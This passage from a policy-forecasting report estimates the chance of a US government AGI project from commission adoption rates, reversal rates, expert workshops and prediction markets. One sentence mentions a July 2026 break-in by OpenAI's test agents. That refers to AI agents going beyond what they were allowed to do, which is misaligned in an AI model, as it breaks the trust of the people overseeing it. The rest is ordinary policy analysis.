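The first count comes from Arab News' *EU yet to fully commit to Draghi’s landmark report*, and the second from CaixaBank Research's *How far has the EU progressed on the Competitiveness Compass?* (2026). Together they suggest slow, steady progress.

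The later counts are harder to compare with the earlier ones, so the rate did not necessarily fall during 2026. Institut Montaigne (2026), a French think tank, used an AI tool to extract 567 recommendations from the report, whereas the European Policy Innovation Council worked with a list of about 380. Splitting one broad recommendation into five narrow ones can change the percentage implemented even when no policy has changed. Institut Montaigne also found that more than half of the recommendations were in formal negotiation, so its figure could rise quickly. *EU falls short on Draghi reform agenda, new report shows* (Vasques, 2026) reported the September figure and its compilers' complaint that the EU was falling behind the rest of the world.

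These counts treat a change to a reporting rule and hundreds of billions of euros of investment as one recommendation each. Banco de España's *The Draghi report, two years on* (2026) found no clear link between the importance of a group of reforms and how quickly it was adopted. Reforms in energy and critical raw materials were expected to have the largest effects, but the EU had carried out nearly 40 percent of the measures on raw materials and barely 1 percent of those on energy. This is evidence against a simple rule that governments do the easy things first, although important reforms are not always expensive.

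### The UN's scientific panel

The UN provides the clearest example of advice leading to a cheap institution. In September 2024, an advisory body of outside experts recommended measures including an international scientific panel on AI, a regular policy dialogue between governments, and a global fund to help poorer countries use the technology. In August 2025, the General Assembly passed a resolution establishing the panel and the dialogue (ITU, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*).

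The panel has 40 members from every region, who serve independently of their governments. It published a preliminary report in time for the first dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the next dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). The resolution came 11 months after the advice, and the panel was working and had published a report 22 months after the advice.

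Funding has lagged behind. Nearly two years after the advisory body reported, the secretary-general said in his United Nations remarks on the panel's report that he would "soon" set out proposals to help countries build the capacity to deal with AI. The panel also has no power over anyone, which made it easier for governments that disagree about AI to vote for it.

### Committees and budgets

The table sorts the clearest requests in these reports by how much new money they needed.

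| Request | New money needed | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Task force to plan the NAIRR | Very little | Congress created it |
| Higher rank for the Pentagon's AI chief | None | Congress ordered it |
| UN scientific panel | Little | Working |
| UN policy dialogue | Little | First session held |
| Thirty more AI research institutes | $200 million a year | Partly funded |
| Full-scale NAIRR | $2.6 billion over six years | Pilot, then a $35 million operations center |
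| National Technology Foundation | $20 billion a year | Smaller directorate within the NSF |
| Non-defense AI research | $32 billion a year | Less than a tenth of that requested for 2026 |
| American chip factories | Tens of billions | $39 billion in subsidies |
| British exascale supercomputer | About £800 million | Up to £750 million; under construction |

All four of the cheap requests succeeded. Of the six expensive ones, only the chip subsidies and the British supercomputer got most of the money requested. The other four each got something smaller that officials could present as progress. For example, spending on AI institutes was $118.5 million in 2023 and $69 million in 2024, which covered existing institutes as well as any new ones.

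Ten cases are too few to give a precise rate, and survivorship bias makes the low-cost group look more successful than it was, because proposed committees that were never created leave little record. The direction of the difference between the groups is more reliable. The 103 recommendations in the AI Action Plan came from the White House itself, so no outside commission had to persuade the government to act on them. Even so, the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) describes agencies responding largely with requests for information, model evaluations, program updates and grant opportunities.

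The two exceptions both funded buildings and equipment in a known place, for a recipient that had campaigned for the money. The chip companies could also credibly threaten to build their factories in Asia if Congress refused. Neither project required a larger appropriation every year, as the $32 billion target did.

Supporters of an AGI program could copy the chip law, whose legislative strategy Kuiken devised, and ask for several years of funding in a single act. But AI companies can threaten to build abroad less credibly than the chipmakers could, because they are already building in the United States with their own money. The chip law also left the factories in private hands, so a similar law for AI would subsidize companies rather than create a government AGI project.

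## How long adoption takes and how often it is undone

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission is better evidence than Tama's or Zegart's studies on how quickly proposals are adopted and how many of those adopted last, because its former staff have graded the same 82 recommendations every year since 2021. Tama checked only what governments had adopted within two years of a commission's report, and Zegart checked once, as of September 2001. A forecaster can't measure speed or survival from a single count.

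Congress set up the commission in 2018 to find a strategy for defending the country against major cyberattacks, and it reported in March 2020. It had the same three disadvantages as the USCC, because its mandate was broad, Congress rather than the president created it, and no crisis preceded it.

### Five years of grades

The figures come from Ma and Montgomery (2025), *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*. Mark Montgomery was the commission's executive director and now runs its successor project at FDD. He and Jiwon Ma call a recommendation "implemented" once Congress has passed a law that includes it, a president has ordered it, or officials have taken some other definitive action. That is closer to adoption than to carrying a measure out. "Nearing implementation" covers partial measures and those with a clear path to approval. "On track" means that someone is considering the proposal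 for a bill or an order, or that there are other signs of progress.

| Grade | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implemented | 22.0% | 30.5% | 40.2% | 47.6% | 35.4% |
| Nearing implementation | 13.4% | 28.0% | 28.0% | 31.7% | 34.1% |
| On track | 43.9% | 26.8% | 22.0% | 12.2% | 17.1% |
| Progress limited | 15.9% | 12.2% | 8.5% | 7.3% | 11.0% |
| Significant barriers | 4.9% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

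The number of Cyberspace Solarium Commission recommendations graded as implemented grew from 18 in 2021 to 39 in 2024, then fell to 29 in 2025. CyberScoop's *US ‘slipping’ on cybersecurity, annual Cyberspace Solarium Commission report concludes* reported that the percentages dropped in every category in 2025, which is impossible because they add up to 100. Only the implemented share shrank, while the shares in the other four grades grew.

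By the 2022 grading, the government had fully implemented 30.5 percent of the Solarium Commission's recommendations, almost exactly the 31 percent that commissions without a crisis usually see "fully adopted". FDD compares that 31 percent with a higher figure for Solarium, 58 percent within two years, but this includes recommendations that were only partly implemented. The period may also have been nearly two and a half years, since the 2025 grades had a cutoff of about 31 August and the 2022 grades may have had a similar one. The commission did well for a panel with 82 requests, many of them minor, but it was less exceptional than its admirers suggest.

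### Commissioners who could write the law

Four of the 14 commissioners were sitting members of Congress, including both chairmen, Senator Angus King and Representative Mike Gallagher. King sat on the Senate Armed Services Committee and Representative Jim Langevin chaired a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee, the two committees that write the NDAA. Montgomery had been policy director of the Senate committee. The commission therefore had several members who could champion its recommendations in Congress, while most commissions have to find a champion after they report.

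Four more commissioners came from the executive branch. An adviser told FDD that they took part because Congress might otherwise pass laws they didn't like. Another commissioner, Suzanne Spaulding, said that an administration normally first sees a commission's report when it is published and then spends months reviewing it, by which point its term is usually over. Montgomery has since called the mixed-branch body "potentially not a completely legal commission", so the arrangement may be hard to copy.

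The staff turned 54 of the 82 recommendations into more than 250 pages of draft legislation. Nine months after the report, 22 of the commission's provisions were in the NDAA for 2021. The commission was also lucky that the pandemic had disrupted lobbying. Montgomery recalled that "people who were looking to fill their NDAA trough had our stuff".

Even with these advantages, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission did not get everything it recommended. Congress showed no interest in creating a single cybersecurity committee in each chamber, which would have taken work away from existing committees. It also has not created a Bureau of Cyber Statistics or passed a national privacy law. The commission's best-known success, the Office of the National Cyber Director in the White House, received $22 million in 2024. The commission's speed is therefore weak evidence of how soon Congress would fund a program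 costing billions.

The USCC has no sitting legislators, so Michael Kuiken's experience as a Senate aide is the nearest it comes to these advantages.

### How ten recommendations slipped back

The number of recommendations graded as implemented fell from 39 to 29 in a year, so at least ten of the original 39, about a quarter, lost that grade. In the interview *Grading the Trump Administration's Cybersecurity Efforts, with Rear Admiral (Ret.) Mark Montgomery* (Cedarbaum, Montgomery and Patja, 2025), Montgomery said most of the slippage was in measures that need a workforce to carry them out.

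Montgomery's main example was the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyber defense agency. The commission had proposed ten kinds of support for it, and by his count the government had provided eight. In 2025 the administration cut its staff by about a third, from 3,300 to 2,200. Montgomery said the agency's acting head saw no appreciable change in its ability to do its job. Montgomery did not believe this, because the cuts had fallen on the newest and most senior employees.

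The State Department's cyber bureau was a more surprising loss, because Congress had written it into law in the NDAA for 2023. The department proposed to downgrade the bureau, cut its staff and funding, and left its top post vacant. Montgomery said the officials who came to reorganize the bureau did not know the law existed, and he thinks the reorganization violated it. Ma and Montgomery moved the recommendation from full to partial implementation.

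Measures that rested on a president's order were even easier to undo. In January 2025, days before leaving office, President Biden ordered federal contractors to submit evidence that their software was secure. President Trump removed that requirement in June. In August the director of national intelligence announced the closure of a cyber intelligence center that the Biden administration had reestablished. Orders also leave agencies to find the funds themselves. Asked about the agency that sets technical standards, Montgomery said the money "attached to an executive order" was "zero". The Genesis Mission also began with an executive order that came without funding.

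Congress resisted some of the cuts. The administration proposed cutting CISA's budget by nearly 17 percent, but the House Appropriations Committee approved a cut of 5 percent. House and Senate appropriators rejected the proposed cuts to the standards agency and gave it more money.

Montgomery is not a neutral judge, because he helped write the recommendations and wants larger cyber agencies. But as an author he would be biased toward reporting success, and he had reported it for four years, which makes the downgrades more believable.

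If no recommendation lost its grade before 2025, the implemented group spent a combined 115 years at risk (18 + 25 + 33 + 39) and had ten losses, a rough reversal rate of about 9 percent a year. At that rate, a measure would have a 63 percent chance of lasting five years. This average is less useful than the timing of the losses, nearly all of which came in one year, right after the presidency changed parties. Because the ten downgrades had one cause, they are closer to a single observation than to ten.

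It is also unclear whether the losses will last. Montgomery expects three to five months of disruption whenever a new party takes over, and the 2025 grades covered only about seven months of the new administration, but he judged that the slippage was worse than usual. A 2026 assessment would help settle this, but FDD's *Cyberspace Solarium Commission* page, which lists the project's work up to 24 November 2026, doesn't include one. Other signs are mixed. The post of national cyber director survived the change of president, and the Senate confirmed Sean Cairncross to it in August 2025. *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government* (Geller, 2026) reports that he was leaving fifteen months later, having lost favor in disputes with other officials over AI security.

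### Three-quarters or one-third

On 9 October 2025, FDD published a claim that three-quarters of the Solarium recommendations "have been implemented". The assessment it published thirteen days later rated 35 percent as fully implemented and 34 percent as nearly implemented.

Adding the two grades together gives just under 70 percent, which does not close the gap. Ma and Montgomery also write that more than three-quarters of all 116 recommendations, including 34 from later papers, are implemented or nearly so. But they count 42 as implemented and 37 as nearly implemented, which is 68 percent. The higher figure may be left over from the year before, when Ma and Montgomery (2024) put about 80 percent of the original 82 in the top two grades in their *2024 Annual Report on Implementation*.

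A more generous count would also include every recommendation graded "on track", which would bring the 2025 total to 87 percent, but that grade is easy to earn. Representative Harrigan's amendment would only have the Pentagon assess the value of an AGI project. That would probably be enough to put the USCC's recommendation on track, although Congress has not budgeted any money for building AGI.

The number of reversals also depends on the test used. The law establishing the State Department's cyber bureau is still in force, so a strict test of formal adoption counts no reversal. Ma and Montgomery downgraded the recommendation because the bureau could no longer do its job. Under their grading, a law or an order is enough to earn the top grade, but keeping it requires a working organization. For a government AGI project, only a working organization should count as adoption.

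### The Space Force took almost 19 years

In January 2001 a congressional commission reported on how the Pentagon managed its satellites and other space forces. Its chairman, Donald Rumsfeld, had stepped down two weeks earlier because President-elect Bush had chosen him as secretary of defense. He took office nine days after the report came out, which gave the commission an unusually powerful supporter.

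The 2001 Space Commission warned of a "Space Pearl Harbor". It thought a separate military department for space was premature, but suggested that the Air Force might later form a Space Corps within its own department, as the Marine Corps is within the Navy Department. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld ordered many of the smaller changes within months. Government auditors reported in 2003 that the Pentagon had completed action on nine of the commission's 13 recommendations.

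On the commission's advice, the Pentagon had put the under secretary of the Air Force in charge of the agency that runs spy satellites, but it separated the two jobs again in 2005. Meanwhile, the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq took up most of the Pentagon's attention, and the Space Corps made no progress. The House voted for one in 2017, over the objections of the Air Force and Defense Secretary Jim Mattis, but negotiators dropped it from the final defense bill. President Trump took up the idea the following year, and Congress created the Space Force, within the Department of the Air Force, in the NDAA he signed on 20 December 2019.

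Whether the creation of the Space Force counts as adoption is debatable. The commissioners had described a separate service as a possible later step, and by 2019 China had shown that it could destroy a satellite in orbit. The president was also enthusiastic about the project. But the service Congress created looks much like the Space Corps the commission described in 2001.

The separate space service considered by the Rumsfeld commission took about ten times as long to create as the Department of Homeland Security, which came 22 months after the Hart-Rudman report, and seven times as long as the genome project. A researcher who checked in 2003 would have called the commission a success because its smaller proposals had been adopted, while one who checked in 2016 for a separate service would have concluded that the idea had failed.

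Cyber forces are now going through a similar process. The Solarium commissioners asked only for a review of the size of the military's cyber teams. Congress later ordered a study of whether cyber should have its own service, and in August 2025 FDD's Solarium project and CSIS set up a commission on how to create one. That commission published its findings in June 2026.

### Proposals that are still open

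The Space Corps shows why a forecaster cannot count pending proposals as failures. If a recommendation is two years old and Congress has not acted, we know only that adoption takes more than two years, if it happens at all. Statisticians call such a case censored because observation stopped before the outcome was known.

Suppose a commission made five proposals ten years ago and five more two years ago. Congress adopted one of the older five within two years and another in its sixth year. It has adopted none of the newer five. Counting the newer five as failures gives a success rate of two in ten, or 20 percent. Leaving them out gives two in five, or 40 percent, but discards half the sample.

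A better method treats each period separately and uses every proposal still open at the time. All ten went through their first two years, and Congress adopted one, so 90 percent remained open. Only four were observed through years three to ten, and Congress adopted one, so 75 percent of those remained open. The chance that a proposal is still open after ten years is 0.9 × 0.75, or 67.5 percent, so the chance of adoption within ten years is 32.5 percent.

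This method assumes that the newer proposals will behave like the older ones once they reach the same age. That assumption can fail if the newer list is more ambitious, for example, if it includes a program costing $100 billion a year. The estimate for the later years also rests on only four proposals.

Montgomery's grading scale goes furthest in treating proposals as open, because it has no grade for failure. Even the lowest grade, "significant barriers", describes a recommendation that is "ready to be taken up if future crises spur action". Hart and Rudman's proposal would have fitted that description in the summer of 2001. But some proposals do end, and the scale can't be used to calculate a failure rate. For example, the House voted down the New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence, and no one still expects it to pass.

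Unlike the Space Corps proposal, the AGI recommendation could also lose its purpose before it is adopted. The military needed satellites throughout the 19-year wait for the Space Force, but the USCC wanted the United States to win a race to AGI. If an American company builds AGI first, the government might buy the system, regulate it or take over the company, but a public program to build the first AGI would no longer make sense. The same would be true if China won, although Congress might then fund a program to catch up. Either event would close the case without adoption, so the possibility of a 19-year wait adds much less to the chances of an AGI project than it did to those of the Space Force.

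### What this means for dates

An executive order can come at any time, but recommendations are more likely to become law around the end of the year, when Congress passes the NDAA. The Solarium Commission reported in March and had provisions in that year's act. The USCC reports in November, when negotiators have nearly finished the text, so its first realistic chance is the act that passes about 13 months later. The provision creating the Pentagon's AGI committee became law 13 months after the USCC's 2024 report. A forecast of an authorization should therefore put most of its probability around the end of each year instead of spreading it evenly over the months.

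Funding comes more slowly than legal authority. CISA was an existing agency with strong supporters, and its budget still took five years to nearly double. An AGI project would start with no budget, so the gap between authorization and large-scale spending could be longer.

The wording of the question also matters, because programs can be ended. "Will the government start an AGI project by the end of 2029?" is more likely to resolve yes than "Will the government have an AGI project at the end of 2029?" If President Trump created a project by executive order in 2028, with money redirected from other programs, the first question would resolve yes. But a new president takes office in January 2029 and could easily end the project before the second question resolves.

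## Estimating the probability and the date

A forecast of a Government AGI project combines measurements, such as the share of commission proposals that governments adopt, with guesses, such as the chance of an AI disaster before the end of 2028. Each guess in the arithmetic below is marked "assumed" so that readers can replace it with their own.

The estimate adds the chance that the government still acts on the USCC's advice to the chance that a program comes about by routes that do not depend on the commission. Those routes account for most of the total.

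### The published rates

The adoption rates that FDD took from Jordan Tama's work are about 31 percent for commissions without a crisis and about half for executive commissions that respond to one. The USCC's 2024 report belongs with the first group, so 31 percent is the natural starting point. But a crisis could still come while the proposal is open. If c is the chance of that, mixing the two rates gives the chance of adoption:

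P = c × 0.50 + (1 − c) × 0.31

A crisis here means a disaster or scandal serious enough to take over the agenda in Congress. The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's test agents fell short of that. If c is 0.3, then P is 0.15 + 0.217, or about 37 percent.

The choice of c has a limited effect because P must lie between 31 and 50 percent. Doubling c to 0.6 raises P only to 42 percent. The formula also goes beyond the evidence, because the 50 percent figure describes panels that a president created in response to a crisis, and a crisis that comes after a report may help it less.

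### Two years without a program

Suppose governments eventually adopt 31 of every 100 proposals like this one, and that three-quarters of those adoptions (assumed) come within two years. By then governments have adopted about 23 of the 100, and 77 are still open. Of those 77, about eight will succeed later, which is 10 percent. More exactly:

0.31 × 0.25 / (1 − 0.31 × 0.75) = 0.0775 / 0.7675 ≈ 0.10

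The two years for the AGI recommendation ended on 19 November 2026. Congress had not authorized or funded a program to build AGI by then, so the starting chance of 31 percent falls by about two-thirds.

The three-quarters figure is hard to check. Of the 39 Cyberspace Solarium recommendations counted as implemented in 2024, 25 (64 percent) had already been counted in 2022, about two and a half years after the report. Using 64 percent instead of 75 gives a remaining chance of 14 percent.

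The 31 percent may already be the two-year rate, because Tama counted what governments adopted within two years. If it is three-quarters of the eventual total, that total is 41 percent, and a recommendation not adopted within two years has a 0.103 / 0.69, or 15 percent, chance of being adopted later. This puts the chance between 10 and 15 percent, and this report uses the lower figure because the AGI proposal has done worse than most at attracting sponsors.

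A crisis would change this. The Hart-Rudman commission's proposal made little progress until the September 11 attacks. Applying the same discount to the 37 percent gives 13 percent, but that treats a crisis in 2028 as if Congress had had two years to respond to it. It makes more sense to use 10 percent for a future without a crisis and estimate the effect of a crisis separately.

### The discount for size

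Most of the recommendations behind the 31 percent figure cost far less than a program to build AGI. Governments granted all four cheap requests in the earlier advisory reports on AI and computing, but provided most of the money for only two of the six expensive ones. This suggests multiplying the estimate by roughly one-third, which lowers it from about 10 percent to 3.4 percent. The one-third is an assumption, because ten cases are too few to establish it.

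This discount applies to a program costing a few billion dollars a year. It should be much steeper for one costing $100 billion a year, because the earlier programs on that scale all followed a major shock.

### Scoring the AGI proposal

The 31 percent is an average over panels with and without powerful supporters, so the next step is to compare the AGI proposal with a typical one. The multipliers in the table are all assumptions. A value above 1 means the proposal is better placed than most.

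| Condition | Position in December 2026 | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis | None that moved Congress | Estimated separately |
| Executive support | Strong for national AI programs, none in public for building AGI | 1.5 |
| Champion | One House member wants a study | 0.8 |
| Draft bill | Only language ordering that study | 0.8 |
| Cost | Up to $100 billion a year | In the size discount |
| Private substitutes | Companies already spend several times that | 0.5 |

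Multiplied together, the four numbers give 0.48, which reduces 3.4 percent to about 1.6 percent.

Executive support is the hardest condition to score. The administration has compared its science program to the Manhattan Project and bought part of Intel, and it has also threatened an AI company. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February 2026 and threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic if it did not accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic did not want its AI used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

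The threat shows that officials are willing to coerce an AI company, which a state project might require. But Hegseth wanted to use technology that Anthropic already had. A government that can get the best models by contract or by threat has less reason to build its own, so the episode supports a multiplier only modestly above 1.

The scores for champion and draft bill are better supported, since the AGI proposal has no subcommittee chairman behind it, unlike Solarium's proposals. FDD also lists conditions that a commission cannot control, including a nonpartisan issue and a Congress without established camps. FDD says cybersecurity offered an "unusual blank page". AGI might have offered one in 2024, but by late 2026 the administration's advisers, the AI companies and more than 1,000 of their employees had taken positions on how fast the technology should advance.

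The USCC's proposal has the advantage of being one big recommendation. In his contribution to Holsti and colleagues, Erik Dahl quotes William Webster, a former director of the CIA and FBI, on why one commission had little influence: "We didn't have one big recommendation to get people's attention." The USCC's recommendation got plenty of attention, but two years later this has led only to a committee and a proposed study.

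### Crises that lead to limits

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of an AI crisis by the end of 2028 and the same chance again in the following two years. The chance of at least one by the end of 2030 is then 1 − 0.7², or 51 percent. Many such crises would make a Government AGI project less likely.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, released Plan A, its idea of the best course America could take. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls it a wish list, not a prediction. In the plan, a series of alarming incidents convinces the US government that it has lost control of the AI race, and the president proposes joint regulation to China. The two countries trace nearly all existing AI chips and move them to data centers that each side can inspect. Private companies keep training models, under a shared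 limit on how capable those models may be.

The post explains the timing with the economist Milton Friedman's idea that political change happens in crises and favors whoever has a plausible plan ready. The USCC's proposal would also be ready after an AI disaster, but it would have to compete with Plan A, Amodei's draft rules and several bills in Congress, all better suited to an accident. Forecasters do not expect the full version of Plan A either. In 2026, users of Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, gave a 9 percent chance to a US-China agreement limiting frontier AI before 2029. Rules for American companies would be more likely than a treaty.

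We assume that one crisis in three favors a race, for example because China turns out to be ahead, and that the government responds to one in three of those with a Government AGI project. The second figure is lower than Tama's 50 percent because officials could instead pay the companies, buy shares in them or take one over. We also assume that a project takes six months to set up, which is between the 43 days Kennedy took to choose the Moon and the 14 months Congress took to create the Department of Homeland Security.

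For a project to exist by the end of 2030, the crisis must come by the middle of that year. The chance of that is 1 − 0.7^1.75, or 46 percent. Multiplying this by one third twice gives about 5 percent.

### A president who simply decides to do it

A project could also start without a crisis or any reference to the USCC. A president could add the goal of building AGI to the Genesis Mission, or tell the Pentagon to combine its AI contracts under one director. The record gives no rate for this. The administration likes national missions and can move money between programs, but in two years it has not created a mission to build AGI. I assume a 2 percent chance each year, which gives 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8 percent, by the end of 2030.

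Under the three estimates, the chance that none of the three events happens is 0.984 × 0.948 × 0.922, or 0.86, which leaves a 14 percent chance of a Government AGI project by the end of 2030. If the chance from the USCC's advice is spread evenly over the four years, the same method gives 7 percent by the end of 2028 and 3 percent by the end of 2027.

The calculation treats the three routes as independent, but a president who welcomes the idea would make all three more likely, so the combined figure should be slightly lower. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a company builds AGI first, which could make a public program pointless. In 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was November 2030, so a company could easily do this within the period.

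### Probabilities by level and date

Four more assumptions are needed to convert the estimate for a Government AGI project into a rough estimate for each of the five levels of adoption. They are that one in five organizations with the stated aim of building AGI would have no real money, that Congress would write half of all projects into law by the same date, that it would give two-thirds of those a yearly budget, and that one project in ten would reach the scale of Apollo. The ranges in parentheses come from setting the main inputs all low or all high.

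| Level of adoption | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study or committee | Already passed | Already passed | Already passed |
| Authorization to build AGI | 2% (under 1–5) | 4% (under 1–11) | 7% (2–19) |
| Dedicated yearly funding | 1% (under 1–4) | 2% (under 1–7) | 5% (1–13) |
| Organization with that stated aim | 4% (under 1–13) | 9% (2–28) | 17% (4–48) |
| Wartime or Apollo scale | Under 1% (up to 1) | Under 1% (up to 2) | 1% (under 1–4) |
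| Government AGI project | 3% (under 1–11) | 7% (2–22) | 14% (3–38) |

An organization is more likely than an authorization from Congress because a president can create an organization by order. The estimates for Congress also depend on timing, since the first realistic chance to enact a new provision is the defense act that passes around the end of 2027.

Apollo scale would be hard to reach even for a government that wanted it. *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?*, by the research group Epoch AI, counts three features as essential to such a project: the US government starts it, private computing power is consolidated, and spending on computing reaches the same share of national output as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at their peak. The paper estimated that the project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations by the end of 2027, which is now one year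 away. But it assumed ample money and political support, and a forecaster has to estimate how likely those are.

If a project does start by the end of 2030, the median start date in this calculation is close to the end of 2028. That date partly reflects the assumption that the chance of a start hardly changes from year to year. A forecaster who expects AI to become steadily more alarming would estimate a later date and a higher total probability of a start by the end of 2030.

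### Which assumptions matter

The next table varies one assumption at a time and keeps the rest at their central values. The last column shows how far each change moves the 14 percent estimate for 2030.

| Assumption | Low | Central | High | Chance by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Genesis Mission counts as an AGI project | – | No | Yes | 14%, or already happened |
| Yearly chance that a president starts one without a crisis | 0.5% | 2% | 5% | 9–24% |
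| AI crisis by the end of 2028 | 15% | 30% | 50% | 12–16% |
| Share of crises that favor a race | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 12–16% |
| Government responds to such a crisis with a project | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 12–16% |
| Starting rate for commission advice | 10% | 31% | 50% | 13–15% |
| Share of adoptions that come within two years | 90% | 75% | 50% | 13–15% |
| Size discount | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 13–15% |

How the project is defined matters more than any of the probabilities. If a national program to use AI in science counts, the project began in November 2025.

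The chance that a president starts a project without being pushed matters most to the forecast and has the least evidence behind it. The base rate matters little. Replacing Amy Zegart's 10 percent with Tama's 50 percent moves the forecast by about two points, because adjusting for two years of silence and the program's cost removes most of the difference.

### An expert workshop

The most careful published forecast comes from a three-hour online workshop that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, held in 2025. *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* (Anderson-Samways and Delaney) reports the estimates of six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. They estimated the probability that a project led by the US government will build the first AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold, assuming an American developer builds it by the end of 2035.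 The average was 34 percent overall, 28 percent among the forecasters and 40 percent among the experts.

A program counted only if the government decided when training started and stopped and acquired the finished model. Participants thought the most likely form was a consortium of several laboratories, at 14 percent, followed by a contract with one company, at 9 percent. They gave a government laboratory and nationalization 4 percent each, and legal compulsion 3 percent.

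Before participants gave their final answers, the organizers showed them 35 past American innovations, sorted into five reference classes. The government had led 78 percent of the megaprojects but only 23 percent of the notable AI systems. Weighting all five classes equally gives 59 percent, and the participants went well below that historical average, at 34 percent. Four said that the government is slow and the system might arrive within a few years. Four thought the government would prefer to support private companies.

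The 34 percent and 14 percent estimates are not directly comparable. The workshop's period is five years longer, and its figure applies only if the technology arrives. Its definition is looser in that a consortium might need coordination rather than public money, as one participant noted, but stricter in that the project must succeed before any company does. Some of these differences raise the workshop's figure relative to the other and some lower it, by unknown amounts.

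The participants were also very unsure, with 90 percent intervals that ran on average from 11 to 61 percent. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports that hours of discussion barely changed their estimates. The initial estimates explained about 90 percent of the variation in the final ones, so the 34 percent is closer to an average of the opinions participants started with than to a conclusion they reached together.

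### Prediction sites and markets

Hardly anyone has published a forecast about the USCC's proposal itself. The one market tied to it was Manifold's *U.S. Congress approves funding for Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, where people bet play money. It would resolve yes only if Congress approved at least $50 billion to $100 billion for the program by 30 June 2025. The price that spring was 5 percent, and Congress did not approve the funding.

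Other forecasts concern a crash program in general. In July 2020, long before the USCC's report, Anthony (2020) asked on Metaculus, *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* The title names no country, so a Chinese project might count. The median answer has changed little, from May 2028 in late 2024 to November 2027 in October 2025 and February 2028 in the 2026 listing, when 91 people had forecast.

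That median is much earlier than the calculation above suggests, but the 2026 forecast needs correcting. It gave a 25% chance of such a project before 10 July 2026, and that date passed without one. Removing that 25%, as in the update on two years of silence, moves the median to between February 2028 and July 2033.

The forecasts on Metaculus are also in some tension. Its users gave an 11 percent chance that a government project would build the first AGI and an 87 percent chance that a for-profit corporation would. In late 2024, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* had given a nationalized organization 12 percent. These forecasts can all be true if governments start late and companies build AGI first. In that case, a government project could exist by 2028 and still make little difference to who builds AGI.

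Manifold's market *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?* stood at 35 percent in early 2025, with 42 traders. It uses strict conditions from Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay, including a move of the core researchers to a secure site. Nearly half of the market's four years have now passed. Assuming traders had spread the 35 percent evenly over the period, the remaining chance would be 0.175 / 0.825, or 21 percent. Aschenbrenner expected the project late in the period, and weighting the probability that way would make the drop smaller.

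A Manifold market with looser criteria, *US or China has created a public AI "Manhattan Project"*, gave probabilities of 59 percent by 2028 and 77 percent by 2030. It counts any single government project of $10 billion or more aimed at AI, including AI safety, in either country. It had seven traders.

Several forecasts estimate the chance that the government takes control of an AI company. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) put the chance of a takeover of an AI company or project before 2029 at 20 percent, and a later Metaculus reading was 23 percent. Manifold's *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* also stood at 23 percent in 2025. After the dispute over the Pentagon's terms, Manifold's *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?* stood at 14 percent, with four traders.

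The figures are higher on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet real money on events. PredictMarketCap's *Will the US government take control of any AI company or project* (2026) gives a price of 37 percent on 18 March for operational control before 2030. A month later the price fell nine points, then recovered within two days, with no obvious cause. Octagon AI (2026) counted a total of 419 contracts traded, which at around 40 cents each cost about $170, far too little for the price to be a reliable estimate.

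| Forecast | Date | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson-Samways and Delaney | 2025 | US government project is first to speed up AI research tenfold, if the US gets there by 2035 | 34% |
| Metaculus | 2026 | First AGI comes from a government project | 11% |
| Metaculus | 2026 | Launch of a Manhattan or Apollo project toward AGI | Median February 2028 |
| Manifold | Early 2025 | US "Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029 | 35% |
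| Manifold | Undated | US or Chinese public AI project of $10 billion or more by 2028 | 59% |
| Metaculus | 2026 | US government controls an AI company or project before 2029 | 23% |
| Octagon AI | April 2026 | The same before 2030, on Kalshi | 40% |

The government could take over a company without starting a project to build AGI. For example, the Pentagon could seize a model for military use and stop there. If we assume that half of all takeovers would leave officials directing further work toward AGI with public money, the 23 percent on Metaculus implies about a 12 percent chance of such a takeover before 2029.

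### A scenario for early 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025, gives no probability for a government project, but it places the decision on whether to start one in February 2027, two months from now. In the story, the leading American company shows officials a system almost as good at hacking as the best humans. A staff member writes the president a memo with options up to full nationalization. The president's advisers from the tech industry say nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and he settles for tighter security rules in the company's contract with the Pentagon.

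China then steals the model. The White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team, and the summary of *AI 2027* says the government also wants more control over the company, but the company keeps building the technology. *AI 2027* expects extremely fast AI progress and a serious theft by a foreign rival, and it still expects a president to try a contract first. This gives some support to halving the odds because private companies can do the work. In July 2025, the *AI 2027* forecast for a key step, an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, moved to a date a year and a half later, so even a reader who trusts the story should not expect that White House meeting in February.

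After corrections for time passed and for takeovers, the published forecasts imply a probability of roughly 12 to 21 percent for a Government AGI project by the end of 2028. The calculation gives 7 percent, with a range of 2 to 22 percent that includes those forecasts. Small numbers of traders and old dates are good reasons to trust the forecasts less, but they are all above 7 percent, so that estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.
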